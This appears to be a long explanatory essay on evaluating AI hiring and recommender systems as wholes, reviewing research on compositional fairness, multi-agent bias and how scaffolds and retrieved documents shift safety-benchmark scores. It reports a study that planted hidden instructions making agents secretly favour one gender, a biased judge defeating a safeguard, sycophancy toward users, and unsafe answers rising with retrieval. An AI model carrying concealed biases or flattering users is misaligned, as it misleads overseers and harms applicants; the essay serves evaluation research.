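The second half of this argument proves less than they claim. Driving tests and medical exams also leave out rare situations, but they can still measure something. Rare situations are a good reason not to treat a high score as a guarantee, especially when a rare mistake could hurt someone.

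They discuss an objection to the first half. Unicorns do not exist, yet a program can learn to recognise pictures of them, so perhaps a benchmark could test moral judgement without moral facts. They reply that the pictures exist and that people agree on what a unicorn looks like, whereas without moral facts a benchmark could measure only preferences or social conventions. In an earlier paper, *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), LaCroix accepts that survey data are the right tool for measuring social acceptability, but says it is a mistake to call the result ethics.

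LaCroix and Luccioni propose talking about values instead, because anyone who claims that a system is aligned with values has to specify which values and whose. The hiring system's vendor, for example, could report how often the system follows the employer's stated policy of excusing parental leave. This is clear and measurable, but it doesn't answer the hardest question, which is whether the employer's values are appropriate. If another employer wanted to avoid hiring parents, a system that rejected them would align perfectly with that employer's values. LaCroix and Luccioni accept that people must still make that judgment.

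### Testing for reasonableness

The best reply rejects the first premise. Snoswell and colleagues agree that outside extreme cases, evaluators can't expect to find a moral ground truth, since reasonable people disagree. Taking a majority vote doesn't help, because different ways of combining people's judgements give different results, and the combined judgements may even be inconsistent. But they think that evaluators can assess moral competence without a single correct answer, as people do with one another. A reasonable system would:

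- reach verdicts within an acceptable range;
- support them with adequate reasons;
- treat morally similar cases consistently;
- make only reasonable mistakes.

Few evaluations work this way so far. Of the 69 papers they surveyed, 52 compared verdicts with some reference standard and 28 assessed consistency, but only 10 checked whether verdicts were reasonable. None tested whether the reasons a model gave actually produced its verdict. Researchers have begun to look beyond verdicts. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) assesses several dimensions of moral competence, and *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) tests the process of moral reasoning.

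The reply rebuts the claim that ethical evaluation needs one right answer for every case, but someone still has to make value judgements about which verdicts are acceptable and which cases are morally similar. Under a proposal for testing moral competence that UAB describes, evaluators would vary both relevant and irrelevant details. Deceiving a spouse to arrange a surprise party differs morally from most other deceptions, but the day of the week makes no difference. Consistency alone isn't enough, since a system that rejected every parent would pass a consistency test.

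Most evaluators of a hiring system can avoid this dispute, because they don't need to measure how ethical the system is overall. They can measure the share of records in which the document reader omits leave, whether or not moral realism is true. The employer still has to defend its view that losing an interview for taking leave is a harm, and its choice of 2% as the limit. LaCroix and Luccioni's argument counts against combining such results into a single ethics score, which would hide those choices.

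### What a simpler system would still get wrong

Some of the difficulty would remain even with a simple system. Suppose the employer abandons the product and ranks applicants by a formula that gives two points for each year of unbroken employment. Anyone could check the calculation by hand, but the employer would still have to show that unbroken employment indicates ability, choose whether to measure disparity as a gap or a ratio, and decide what fairness means. People would also still disagree on moral questions.

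Well-known cases show that simple tools have these problems. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It combines its inputs in a regression, a standard statistical formula, and gives a score from one to ten. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. But an arrest depends on the actions of the police as well as the defendant, so the score could be misleading even if the formula predicted arrests perfectly.

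With the formula, however, an evaluator could see directly how many points an applicant lost for two years of leave. Tracing the harm would still be hard, but she would have far fewer steps to investigate between a measurement and its effect.

In the five-part system, how to interpret a component's measurement also depends on the other components. If 2% of records omit leave, few people may lose an interview as long as the language model mostly ignores gaps in employment. If the vendor switches to a model that penalises gaps heavily, the same 2% will lead to more lost interviews, and the vendor will have to set the criterion again.

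## Checking whether fair parts make a fair system

An employer that has chosen a measure and a criterion may hope to test one component at a time, which is cheaper than testing the whole system. Suppose the hiring system selects people in two stages. The language model passes everyone it scores above 60, and the recruiter passes everyone whose CV persuades her. An evaluator tests each stage separately on all 200 applicants, 100 from group 1 and 100 from group 2. Each stage passes 50 people from each group, so neither shows a disparity.

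The employer interviews only the people who pass both stages:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass both stages | 45 | 25 |
| Pass only the language model's stage | 5 | 25 |
| Pass only the recruiter's stage | 5 | 25 |
| Pass neither stage | 45 | 25 |

The interview rate is 45% for group 1 and 25% for group 2. The ratio is 0.56, far below the 0.8 minimum under the 80% rule (the four-fifths guideline in the United States).

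The two stages agree about 90 of the 100 people in group 1. In group 2 they are independent, so an applicant who passes one stage is no more likely than anyone else in the group to pass the other. The pass rates could not show this difference because they don't record who passed. When each stage passes half of a group, the share that passes both can be anything from zero to a half. The difference may arise because both stages work better for group 1. They may reliably pick the same strong applicants in that group, while their decisions about group 2 are close to random because neither the model's training data nor the recruiter's experience includes many careers like those of group 2.

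The evaluator would have found the problem by testing the recruiter on the people who reach her. She passes 45 of the 50 people in group 1 who pass the language model's stage (90%), but only 25 of the 50 in group 2 (50%). A group's interview rate is the share that passes the first stage multiplied by the share of those people who pass the second, so if both shares are equal across groups, the interview rates are too. This makes the composition premise true for selection rates, but the evaluator is no longer testing the recruiter in isolation. If the vendor changes the language model, different people will reach her, and the evaluator will have to test her again.

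Unfair stages can also cancel each other out. Suppose the language model passes 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2, and the recruiter passes 40% of the group 1 applicants who reach her and 60% of those from group 2. Each stage fails the 80% rule, but the employer interviews 24% of each group (0.6 × 0.4). If the vendor then corrected the language model to pass 50% of each group, the interview rates would become 20% and 30%, and the whole system would fail the rule. Even when the group rates are equal, a strong applicant from group 2 whom the language model wrongly rejects gains nothing when the recruiter favours someone else from that group.

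### Similar people, similar chances

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) began the theoretical study of these problems. It mainly uses individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for a given task have similar chances of each outcome. A metric D(u, v) measures how different two people u and v are for that task, from 0 if the system should treat them identically to 1 if they differ as much as possible. If p<sub>u</sub> and p<sub>v</sub> are their chances of selection, the system is individually fair when |p<sub>u</sub> − p<sub>v</sub>| ≤ D(u, v) for every pair.

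The metric D is hard to find. Dwork and Ilvento call this the main practical barrier to using the definition, and they assume that a suitable metric exists. An employer would have to decide how different any two applicants are, and a metric that counted unbroken employment would let the employer treat a parent who had taken leave very differently from an equally able applicant who had not.

Even with a perfect metric, two individually fair stages can combine unfairly. Suppose two applicants are 0.1 apart on the metric, and each stage gives the first a 0.9 chance of passing and the second a 0.8 chance. If the stages decide independently, the applicants' chances of passing both are 0.81 and 0.64. The difference is now 0.17, more than the 0.1 that individual fairness allows.

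The difference shrinks when the chances are lower. If each stage passes the two applicants with chances of 0.3 and 0.2, their chances of passing both stages are 0.09 and 0.04, so the gap falls from 0.1 to 0.05. If neither stage gives anyone more than a 0.5 chance, two independent stages that are individually fair under the same metric are always individually fair together. This is encouraging, since most screening rejects most people. But the ratio between the two applicants' chances also falls, from 0.67 to 0.44. The second stage makes the system fairer when measured by the gap but less fair when measured by the ratio, so the employer's choice of measure matters more with each stage it adds.

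Dwork and Ilvento distinguish several ways in which decisions can combine:

- In task-competitive composition, several tasks compete for the same person and at most one of them wins, as when two advertisers want the same space on a web page.
- In functional composition, a logical rule combines several decisions. A student may need a place at a college and enough financial aid to take it up, or may need only one offer from any of several colleges.
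- In dependent composition, one person's outcome depends on other people's. An employer that interviews applicants in order and stops at the first good one never considers those further down, who may be lower on the list because they had no friends at the firm to tell them about the job.

The two-stage hiring system is a case of functional composition, because an applicant must pass both stages. Dwork and Ilvento prove a counterpart of the result above for people who need only one success, such as an offer from any college. Adding another individually fair college to a fair set preserves fairness if everyone already had at least a 0.5 chance of an offer and the new college gives everyone at least a 0.5 chance. They assume the colleges decide independently, but employers that rent the same screening product may not, and an applicant whom the product underrates could be rejected by all of them.

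### When two purposes compete for one person

Dwork and Ilvento's main example is online advertising. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally qualified for a job, so their distance under the job metric is 0, but Ana is much more likely to buy household goods. A household-goods firm bids to show her an advertisement with probability 0.5 and to show Ben one with probability 0.1. An employer bids for each of them with probability 0.8. Both advertisers are individually fair by the metrics for their own tasks. The household-goods firm pays more and wins whenever both bid, so the chance of seeing the job advertisement is:

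- for Ana, (1 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 0.40;
- for Ben, (1 − 0.1) × 0.8 = 0.72.

Neither advertiser did anything wrong by its own standard, and a test of the employer's bids would find no difference between Ana and Ben. Changing the rule for choosing between bids does not remove the problem. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any such rule, and any two tasks whose metrics allow distances between 0 and 1, some individually fair advertisers are unfair in combination.

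This theorem shows that unfair combinations exist, but not that they are common. As evidence that such combinations occur in practice, Dwork and Ilvento cite field research by Lambrecht and Tucker on ads for science and technology careers. The ads were meant to be gender-neutral, but strong demand for some groups' attention could make delivery uneven.

A simple remedy is for the platform to choose at random which advertiser may bid for each person, before looking at anyone's characteristics, and then run only that advertiser's procedure. If both advertisers are equally likely to be chosen, Ana and Ben each have a 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 chance of seeing the job advertisement. The platform can do this without changing either advertiser's procedure or asking them to cooperate. But it achieves fairness here only by lowering Ben's chance from 0.72, and does not raise Ana's. Dwork and Ilvento acknowledge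 that the method reduces the number of advertisements shown. The platform could raise both people's chances of seeing the job advertisement by choosing the employer more often, but the household-goods firm would then have fewer chances to bid.

Randomness also helps with dependent composition. An employer with a fixed number of places can shuffle the full list of applicants and apply a fair procedure to each in turn until the places are full, taking people from the end of the list if too few pass. This removes the advantage of hearing about the job early. It works only if the employer knows how many applicants there are. Dwork and Ilvento prove that no method can guarantee fairness if an adversary chooses the order in which applicants arrive, their total number is unknown, and the employer must decide on each one immediately.

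Some goals conflict however the employer arranges the components. Suppose the employer must choose 20 people, at least half of them from group A. Group A has 10 applicants and group B has 50, with the same spread of ability. The employer has to take everyone in A and can take only 10 people, or 20%, from B. At least one person in B therefore has a chance of no more than 20%, while an equally able person in A is certain to be chosen. The employer cannot meet the requirement for group A and also give equally able people similar chances.

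Measures of fairness between groups can also hide the exclusion of a subgroup, which Dwork and Ilvento illustrate with new mothers. Suppose there are 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women, 40 of the women are new mothers, and the household-goods firm always wins the bidding for the new mothers' attention. If the employer bids for 60% of everyone, its advertisement reaches 60 men but only 36 women. If it then bids for every woman to close the gap, the advertisement reaches 60 men and 60 women. The measure by gender now shows equality, but the advertisement still reaches no new mothers. The employer may be unable to detect this, because its data are unlikely to include parental status and the law may forbid it to ask.

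### Multiplying fair scores

Worst-case theorems don't show how serious the problem is in real systems. *Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2021) examines this for recommender systems, which rank items such as books or videos for a user. Often one model predicts whether the user will click on an item, others predict how satisfied the user will be, and the system multiplies their scores.

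They give a small example with four books, two by white authors and two by non-white authors:

| | Non-white author 1 | Non-white author 2 | White author 1 | White author 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a click | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Predicted rating after a click | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Ranking by either component's score alone puts one book by a non-white author first and the other last, with the two white authors' books in between. Each group has one book in the top half, which Wang and colleagues count as equal exposure. Ranking by the product of the two scores puts both white authors' books on top. Each book's scores add up to 0.5, but the white authors' scores are closer together, which makes their products larger. As with the two hiring stages, the disparity comes from how the components' results are related within each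 group, and a test of one component can't detect that.

Wang and colleagues then worked out conditions under which fairness does carry over. One theorem concerns exposure when the top half of a ranking gets more attention than the bottom half, so that what matters is whether each group's median score is the same. The argument has four steps:

1. Taking logarithms turns the product of the scores into a sum without changing the ranking.
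2. Suppose each group's log scores are symmetric around their middle value, for each component and for the sum. Then the median of each equals its mean.
3. Means add up, so under these conditions medians do too.
4. If the two groups have equal medians on each component, they therefore have equal medians on the sum.

The symmetry matters because medians do not generally add up. Wang and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which one group began with far more exposure than the other, a gap of just over 0.5 in their shares of the total. Adjusting both components to give the groups the same distribution of scores cut the gap to about 0.04 when the two components' scores were independent, but left a gap of 0.25 when one group's scores on the two components moved in opposite directions.

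Another theorem deals with the accuracy of rankings. In the simplest favourable case, the components all order each pair of items the same way, so their product does too.

### Testing what one component contributes

An evaluator can also test whether fairness carries over in a particular system without checking these conditions. Wang and colleagues simulate the repair of one component and measure the effect on the whole system. In the simplest version, the evaluator ranks each group's items by that component's score. She replaces the top score in group B with the top score in group A, the second with the second, and so on, so that both groups have the same distribution. Then she multiplies the new scores by the other components' unchanged scores and measures the system's disparity again. She doesn't have to retrain anything, but she needs every component's scores and each item's group.

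They applied this to a large working recommender with three components, one for clicks and two for different signs of satisfaction. They measured how often the system ranked an item the user clicked above one the user did not. It did so 59% of the time when the clicked item came from group A and 74% when it came from group B, a gap of 15.5 percentage points. Simulating the repair of any one component reduced the gap to between 7 and 13 points, and simulating the repair of all three reduced it to about 2 points.

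Then they retrained the components with a penalty for unfairness. Retraining any one of them left a gap between 0.067 and 0.088, while retraining all three separately reduced it to 0.013. So separate teams could achieve most of the improvement in this system by working on their own models. Wang and colleagues think this is because most of its components were correlated, which makes the conditions they set out easier to meet.

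The simulation was less successful at showing which component to repair first. In the simulation, repairing the first satisfaction component helped most and repairing the second helped least. After retraining, the order was exactly the reverse:

| Component repaired | Gap in the simulations | Gap after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| First satisfaction component | 0.074 to 0.078 | 0.088 |
| Click component | 0.088 to 0.094 | 0.080 |
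| Second satisfaction component | 0.121 to 0.126 | 0.067 |

This doesn't prove the method unreliable, because the data had changed slightly between the two exercises and the differences after retraining are small. But a team using the method with the budget to fix only one component would have chosen the one that helped least.

The same idea works outside recommenders. The vendor simulated a repair of the document reader when it added parental leave to 200 records, but it checked only how the language model's scores changed. Extending the test to the recruiter would be harder, because someone who has already seen an application may remember it.

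### Models that discuss a decision

Wang and colleagues' recommender combines scores with a fixed formula. A multi-agent system, in which several agents exchange messages or share work, has no such formula. Agents can read each other's reasons and change their answers. Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, tested 20 such systems on two standard datasets. Twelve predicted whether each of 488 people earned more than $50,000 a year, and eight predicted whether each of 763 customers of a German bank was a high credit risk. The paper describes every system as a group of three different language models, although the full results seem to include three larger groups.

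The models discussed each case in one of two formats. In Memory, each model read what the others had written and suggested refinements. In Collective Refinement, each wrote a draft alone and revised it after reading the other drafts. Discussion continued until all the models agreed or five rounds had passed. Madigan and colleagues then compared each system with its members working alone. One of their measures was the accuracy gap, the difference between accuracy for men and accuracy for women.

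In the typical comparison, discussion reduced this gap slightly. The median change was −3% on the income data and −8% on the credit data. But some comparisons showed large increases. On the income data, the 95th percentile was a rise of 38% and the 99th a rise of 129%. Madigan and colleagues conclude that the bias of a multi-agent system cannot be predicted from its members, and they illustrate this with three systems from the income data:

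| Members | Accuracy gap of each alone | Gap with Memory | Gap with Collective Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.099 |

The first row is the apparent case of emergent bias, since the system has a larger gap than any of its members. The increase from 0.115 to 0.133 is small, however, for a test on 488 people. The standard error of a result is roughly how much it would typically vary from one sample to another of the same size. If a third of the people were women and accuracy was about 80% for both sexes, the standard error of a single gap would be

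√(0.8 × 0.2 / 325 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 163) ≈ 0.04.

The increase is about half of that. This comparison is a little unfair to Madigan and colleagues, because they tested the system and its members on the same people. Both are likely to get a person wrong if that person's income is hard to guess, and such shared errors cancel out when one gap is subtracted from the other. Only people whom one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the change in the gap. If there were 24 such people, or 5%, the standard error of the change would be about 0.02, still slightly more than the change itself. A net difference of three women or six men would be enough to produce that change. The paper does not give results for each person, so the actual paired standard error is unknown.

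Emergence looks rarer in the full results than in the examples. Discussion pushed the accuracy gap above that of the system's worst member in three of the 21 income results, by at most 0.021, and in none of the 16 credit results, counting each discussion format separately. The increase was sometimes larger on other measures. In one system, the gap in precision (the share of "high income" predictions that were correct) reached 0.231, compared with 0.195 for its worst member.

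Much of the long tail comes from dividing by small numbers. Madigan and colleagues express each change as a percentage of one member's gap. A gap can't fall by more than 100%, but it can rise by any percentage if it starts close enough to zero, so this method tends to produce a long tail of increases. On the income data, GPT-4o mini alone had an accuracy gap of only 0.052. The other two models in the system had gaps of 0.142 and 0.108, and the three together had a gap of 0.121 or 0.117, depending on the format. That is 133% or 125% higher than GPT-4o mini's gap, but lower than the worst member's. These are the only two comparisons on the income data in which the accuracy gap more than doubled, and in both the system's gap was between its members' gaps, as an average would be.

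The summary figures for the credit data also disagree with the full results. The summary puts the 99th percentile at a rise of 131%, but with only 48 comparisons, that percentile should be close to the largest rise, which is roughly 600% in the full results (from 0.006 to 0.044). For another measure, the gap in true positive rates, the summary gives a median fall of 80%, but the largest fall in the full results is 58%. The full results are probably more reliable.

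The design also makes it hard to attribute the changes to discussion. The prompts for single models told them not to give reasons, while the discussion prompt asked for a reason with each answer. Some of the difference may therefore come from explaining an answer rather than from discussion. Asking the single models for reasons too would make the comparison fairer.

The study is therefore weak evidence that discussion creates new bias, but it supports the recommendation to test the system as a whole. If a bank chose GPT-4o mini for its small gap and then put it in a discussion with two other models, the system's gap would be more than twice as large as the model's own.

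### The same bias in several agents

In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a bias, which is easier to trace through a system than the biases already present in the models that Madigan and colleagues studied. Their agents predicted which secondary-school students would fail a course. A hidden instruction told some agents to favour female students in borderline cases, or male students in other runs, and not to mention it.

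They tested three arrangements. In the simplest, one agent made the predictions. In another, an explanation agent first summarised patterns in the data for the prediction agent. The most elaborate added a conventional statistical model, which never received the instruction, and a judge agent, which decided cases where the statistical model and the prediction agent disagreed.

The measure, Favor Bias Strength, adds the fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's. If the untouched system predicts failure for 40% of each group, and the instruction changes this to 25% of female students and 45% of male students, the strength is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. Comparing each system with its untouched version separates the planted bias from any existing disparity.

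The largest effects came from Gemini 3, on data from a mathematics course, with the instruction to favour female students:

| Agents with the instruction | Explanation and prediction agents | With statistical model and judge added |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation agent only | 0.228 | 0.103 |
| Prediction agent only | 0.476 | 0.077 |
| Judge only | – | 0.008 |
| Sum of the separate effects | 0.704 | 0.188 |
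| All agents together | 0.497 | 0.366 |

With two agents, the joint effect was well below the sum of the separate effects and barely above the effect of the prediction agent alone, but with the judge it was nearly double the sum. In the abstract, Wu and colleagues mention only that the joint bias can exceed the sum, though they acknowledge in the text that it did not with two agents.

Both results make sense. The explanation and prediction agents were probably pushing many of the same borderline students in the same direction, and a student can move from "fail" to "pass" only once. The judge arrangement guards against one biased agent at a time. If only the prediction agent is biased, it disagrees with the statistical model more often, but an unbiased judge can overrule it. If only the judge is biased, few cases reach it. When both are biased, the prediction agent creates the disagreements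 and the judge settles them in the same direction. Wu and colleagues likewise attribute the failure to disagreements becoming more frequent and sending more cases to a biased judge.

The safeguard was still useful. When a prediction agent was instructed to favour female students in the mathematics data, the safeguard cut the average effect of that agent's bias by 74% across the five language models. Even when every agent was biased, Gemini 3's result was lower than in the two-agent arrangement.

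The near-doubling did not hold across models, although Wu and colleagues write that the others behaved similarly. In the same test, the joint effect was smaller than the sum for three of the five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.090 against 0.184), DeepSeek V3.2 (0.083 against 0.128) and Qwen 3.6 Plus (0.143 against 0.194). For GPT-5.4 it was larger (0.103 against 0.070), but the difference was less than the likely sampling error. Gemini 3's excess is too large to dismiss as sampling error, even though the test set had only about 79 students. On data from a Portuguese-language course, Gemini 3's excess was much smaller (0.140 against 0.113).

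So an evaluator has to test faults together, because their combined effect may be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Three agents have seven combinations to test, but the hiring system's seven components have 127. She can begin with components that are likely to fail in the same way for the same reason, such as a document reader and a filter that share a language model. If a safeguard shares a model with the component it checks, she should also test that pair early, because a test with only one of them at fault would make the safeguard look better than it is.

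## Testing the model inside the system people use

An evaluator of the hiring system may never test the language model herself. The model's developer has probably published its scores on well-known benchmarks, and the vendor can cite them as evidence that the product is safe and unbiased. Developers usually get these scores by sending each question straight to the model, without a document reader, retriever or recruiter. The vendor's argument therefore depends on the match premise, because the scores must still hold once the model is part of the product.

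### Is safety a property of the model?

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. One example is phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email itself can be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is on the linked page, which the model writing the email never sees. A developer could therefore make the model refuse to write phishing emails only by making it refuse to write any emails. People can also do harm by combining models that are each safe alone, as *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed.

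Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse, and they think their argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They also accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used, and that developers should train models to refuse to produce it. But the parental-leave case has the same structure as the phishing case, although it involved no misuse. The language model could not excuse leave that was missing from the record, and further training would not have added the leave to the record.

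Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't think work on models is useless. Cullen is discussing where to fix a problem, which is a separate question from where to measure it. A developer may be right to reduce a model's bias by retraining it, but someone still has to test the hiring system to find out whether applicants are treated more fairly.

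Neither side measured how far a model's score carries over to a system. Doing so requires testing the same models on the same questions with and without a scaffold.

### The same models in four set-ups

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran such an experiment on six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 4 Maverick. It was preregistered, meaning that Gringras published the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting the data. The models answered questions from four benchmarks:

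- Bias: 800 questions about people from different social groups. Sometimes the passage contains the answer, and sometimes it doesn't, so that "unknown" is correct.
- Truthfulness: 817 questions with common misconceptions among the answer options.
- Sycophancy: 500 questions from users who reveal their own opinions. A model passes if it does not simply choose the answer that the user would like.
- Refusals: 500 requests, of which a model should answer 375 and refuse 125.

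Each model answered questions in four set-ups. In the direct set-up, it just answered the question. With ReAct, it wrote out its reasoning and could use a calculator, a scratchpad or a text search of the question. In the multi-agent set-up, a second copy of the model criticised the answer, and the first copy could revise its answer once. With map-reduce, the model split the question into sub-questions, separate calls to the model ("workers") each answered one, and a final call combined their answers.

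After exclusions, this produced 60,112 scored evaluations:

| Set-up | Safe answers | Change from direct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 75.9% | – |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points |
| Multi-agent | 75.0% | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points |

The map-reduce scaffold caused a loss of 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra failure for every 14 questions. Gringras had decided in advance to treat any effect within 2 points of zero as negligible, and the effects of ReAct and the multi-agent set-up both fell within that range.

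These two results are less reassuring than they look. The ReAct scaffold called the model again only if the model used a tool, which happened in about a quarter of the runs. In the rest, ReAct was a single call with a different prompt, so a small effect is unsurprising. The multi-agent average combines gains and losses. The critic raised the truthfulness score by 4.1 points and the sycophancy score by 2.1, but accuracy on bias questions whose passages contained the answer fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. The multi-agent effect was within the 2-point margin on only one of the four benchmarks, refusals.

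### How the answer options disappeared

Most of the map-reduce loss came from the truthfulness and bias benchmarks. The truthfulness score fell from 83.5% to 64.2%. On the ambiguous bias questions, DeepSeek V3.2 chose a biased answer 2.7% of the time when it answered directly and 28.9% of the time with map-reduce.

To find out why accuracy fell when questions were split, Gringras recorded what each call received in 150 map-reduce runs. Answer options were present in 75 of the 150 original questions but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. The workers were therefore mostly answering open questions, and the final call, which did receive the options, had to turn their answers into a choice. Longer reasoning alone does not explain the loss, since accuracy changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points when models reasoned at length without splitting the question.

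Gringras then gave the options back to every worker, with an instruction to consider them, and tested five models on 200 of the bias and truthfulness questions.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
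| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The missing options probably caused much of the loss for four of the models. The exact shares are uncertain, because the note also changed the workers' instructions.

People who use deployed systems rarely supply a list of answer options, so a vendor can't use the 7.3 points to estimate how many extra failures its own users will see. But a scaffold that drops answer options can also drop information users need. Suppose one worker in the vendor's system reads an applicant's education, another reads the employment history, and only the final call receives the criteria. The second worker may report a two-year gap without mentioning the parental leave, because it wasn't given the rule that excuses leave. The final call has that rule but can't apply it without a record of the leave. Gringras recommends checking how often safety-critical instructions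 reach the last worker, which the vendor could do by reading the inputs to a sample of calls.

The details of a scaffold matter as well as its type. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building such systems, has a map-reduce version in which workers also receive the original question. DeepSeek V3.2's score on 50 bias questions fell 4 points with this version and 28 points with Gringras's. Fifty questions is a small sample, but the difference is large. A vendor that knew only that its product used "map-reduce" could not tell which result to expect.

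### Opposite effects on different models

Map-reduce barely changed the average sycophancy score, but it changed some models' scores a lot. The table shows how often each model resisted agreeing with the user. Gemini 3 Pro is missing because an older version of Gemini answered those questions by mistake.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
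| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

A vendor that chose the model with the best direct score would pick Opus 4.6, which ranked third of five with map-reduce. If it looked up the scaffold's average effect instead, it would conclude that map-reduce made no difference.

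One possible cause is the way each model split the questions. Gringras searched the sub-questions for the user's politics, values or stated opinions, and found them for 50% of the items with Opus 4.6 and 26% with Llama 4. Opus 4.6 resisted agreeing with the user 19% of the time when the sub-questions included these details and 46% when they didn't. Llama 4 showed a similar difference. So a model that copied the user's views into its sub-questions may have passed the pressure to agree on to its workers. But the analysis was exploratory, and the questions in which a model repeated the user's views may already have been harder. Llama 4 also started so low that it had little room to get worse.

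### How much the test itself matters

The results so far support testing the whole system, but another of Gringras's findings seems to count against it. Scaffold choice explained only 0.5% of the variance in results, while benchmark choice explained 15.1%.

A scaffold can cause one extra failure in every 14 answers and still explain hardly any of the variance in pass-or-fail results. The overall pass rate, p, is about 0.74, so the variance of a single result is p(1 − p) ≈ 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.19. The variance of the four set-ups' average pass rates is about 0.0009, a little under 0.5% of 0.19.

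The benchmark's share is larger mainly because some benchmarks are much harder than others. When answering directly, the models passed 90.8% of the bias questions but only 33.8% of the sycophancy questions. An evaluator worried about bias would not switch to a sycophancy test, so the comparison doesn't help her decide whether to include the scaffold, though it does help her judge composite scores, which depend heavily on the mix of benchmarks. Gringras estimated the reliability of a composite safety score at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. That interval is too wide to justify releasing or withholding a model based on a single composite score.

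The effect of question format is harder to explain away. Five models answered 220 questions in two versions, one with answer options and one without:

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

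Changing only the question format moved the three safety scores by about 5 to 20 points and changed which model looked best. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic on multiple-choice questions, scoring 57% to Opus 4.6's 42%, but Opus 4.6 led 75% to 60% on open-ended questions.

This measurement problem would remain even if the employer used one model and nothing else. It weakens the claim that AI is hard to evaluate because it is complex, at least for average scores. But for particular combinations, such as Opus 4.6 with map-reduce, the scaffold can matter as much as the format.

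Question format does not fully explain map-reduce's lower scores either. Its workers received open-ended questions, but the open-ended versions of the bias and truthfulness questions got higher scores. Map-reduce may have scored lower because the workers' answers had to be matched to options they had never seen, or because splitting the task lost other context. Gringras's data can't separate these causes.

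The differences in the table combine the effects of format and scorer, because a program read the chosen option from each multiple-choice answer, while another language model judged the open-ended ones. Changing the scorer alone can have a large effect. An earlier version of the study used keywords to detect refusals. When Gringras replaced the keywords with a language-model judge, four of five exploratory findings disappeared, reversed or shrank. One result for DeepSeek V3.2 changed from a fall of 14.2 points to a rise of 3.6.

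Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement between two scorers. It is 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.35 for the keywords and the judge, and 0.86 for the judge and a second language model. But when a third model scored about 50 of the refusal answers, mostly long ones, kappa was only 0.49. Agreement between models also doesn't prove that they are right, because they may make the same mistakes.

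The study has other limits:

- Three of the four main benchmarks were multiple choice, the format most exposed to the loss of answer options.
- No scaffold could search the web or a collection of documents.
- Claude Opus 4.6 was the main model used to build the testing software, and it was also one of the models tested. Without it, the map-reduce loss was 5.6 points.
- A configuration error gave the scaffolds only half the planned maximum length for answers.

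Gringras has released the code and asks other researchers to repeat the work with software built by a different model. The finding that map-reduce lowered the average seems reliable, since it held in all 18 main alternative analyses, but the size of the loss in a commercial product is unknown.

### Adding documents

Many deployed systems, including the hiring system, give the model documents. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested whether this can make a model less safe even when the documents are harmless. They gave eleven models 5,592 harmful questions that a system should refuse to answer. The models answered from their own knowledge, and then again with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that best matched each question. An automated judge classified the answers as safe or unsafe.

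Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently when given documents, and unsafe answers rose sharply. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most robust, with very low rates throughout.

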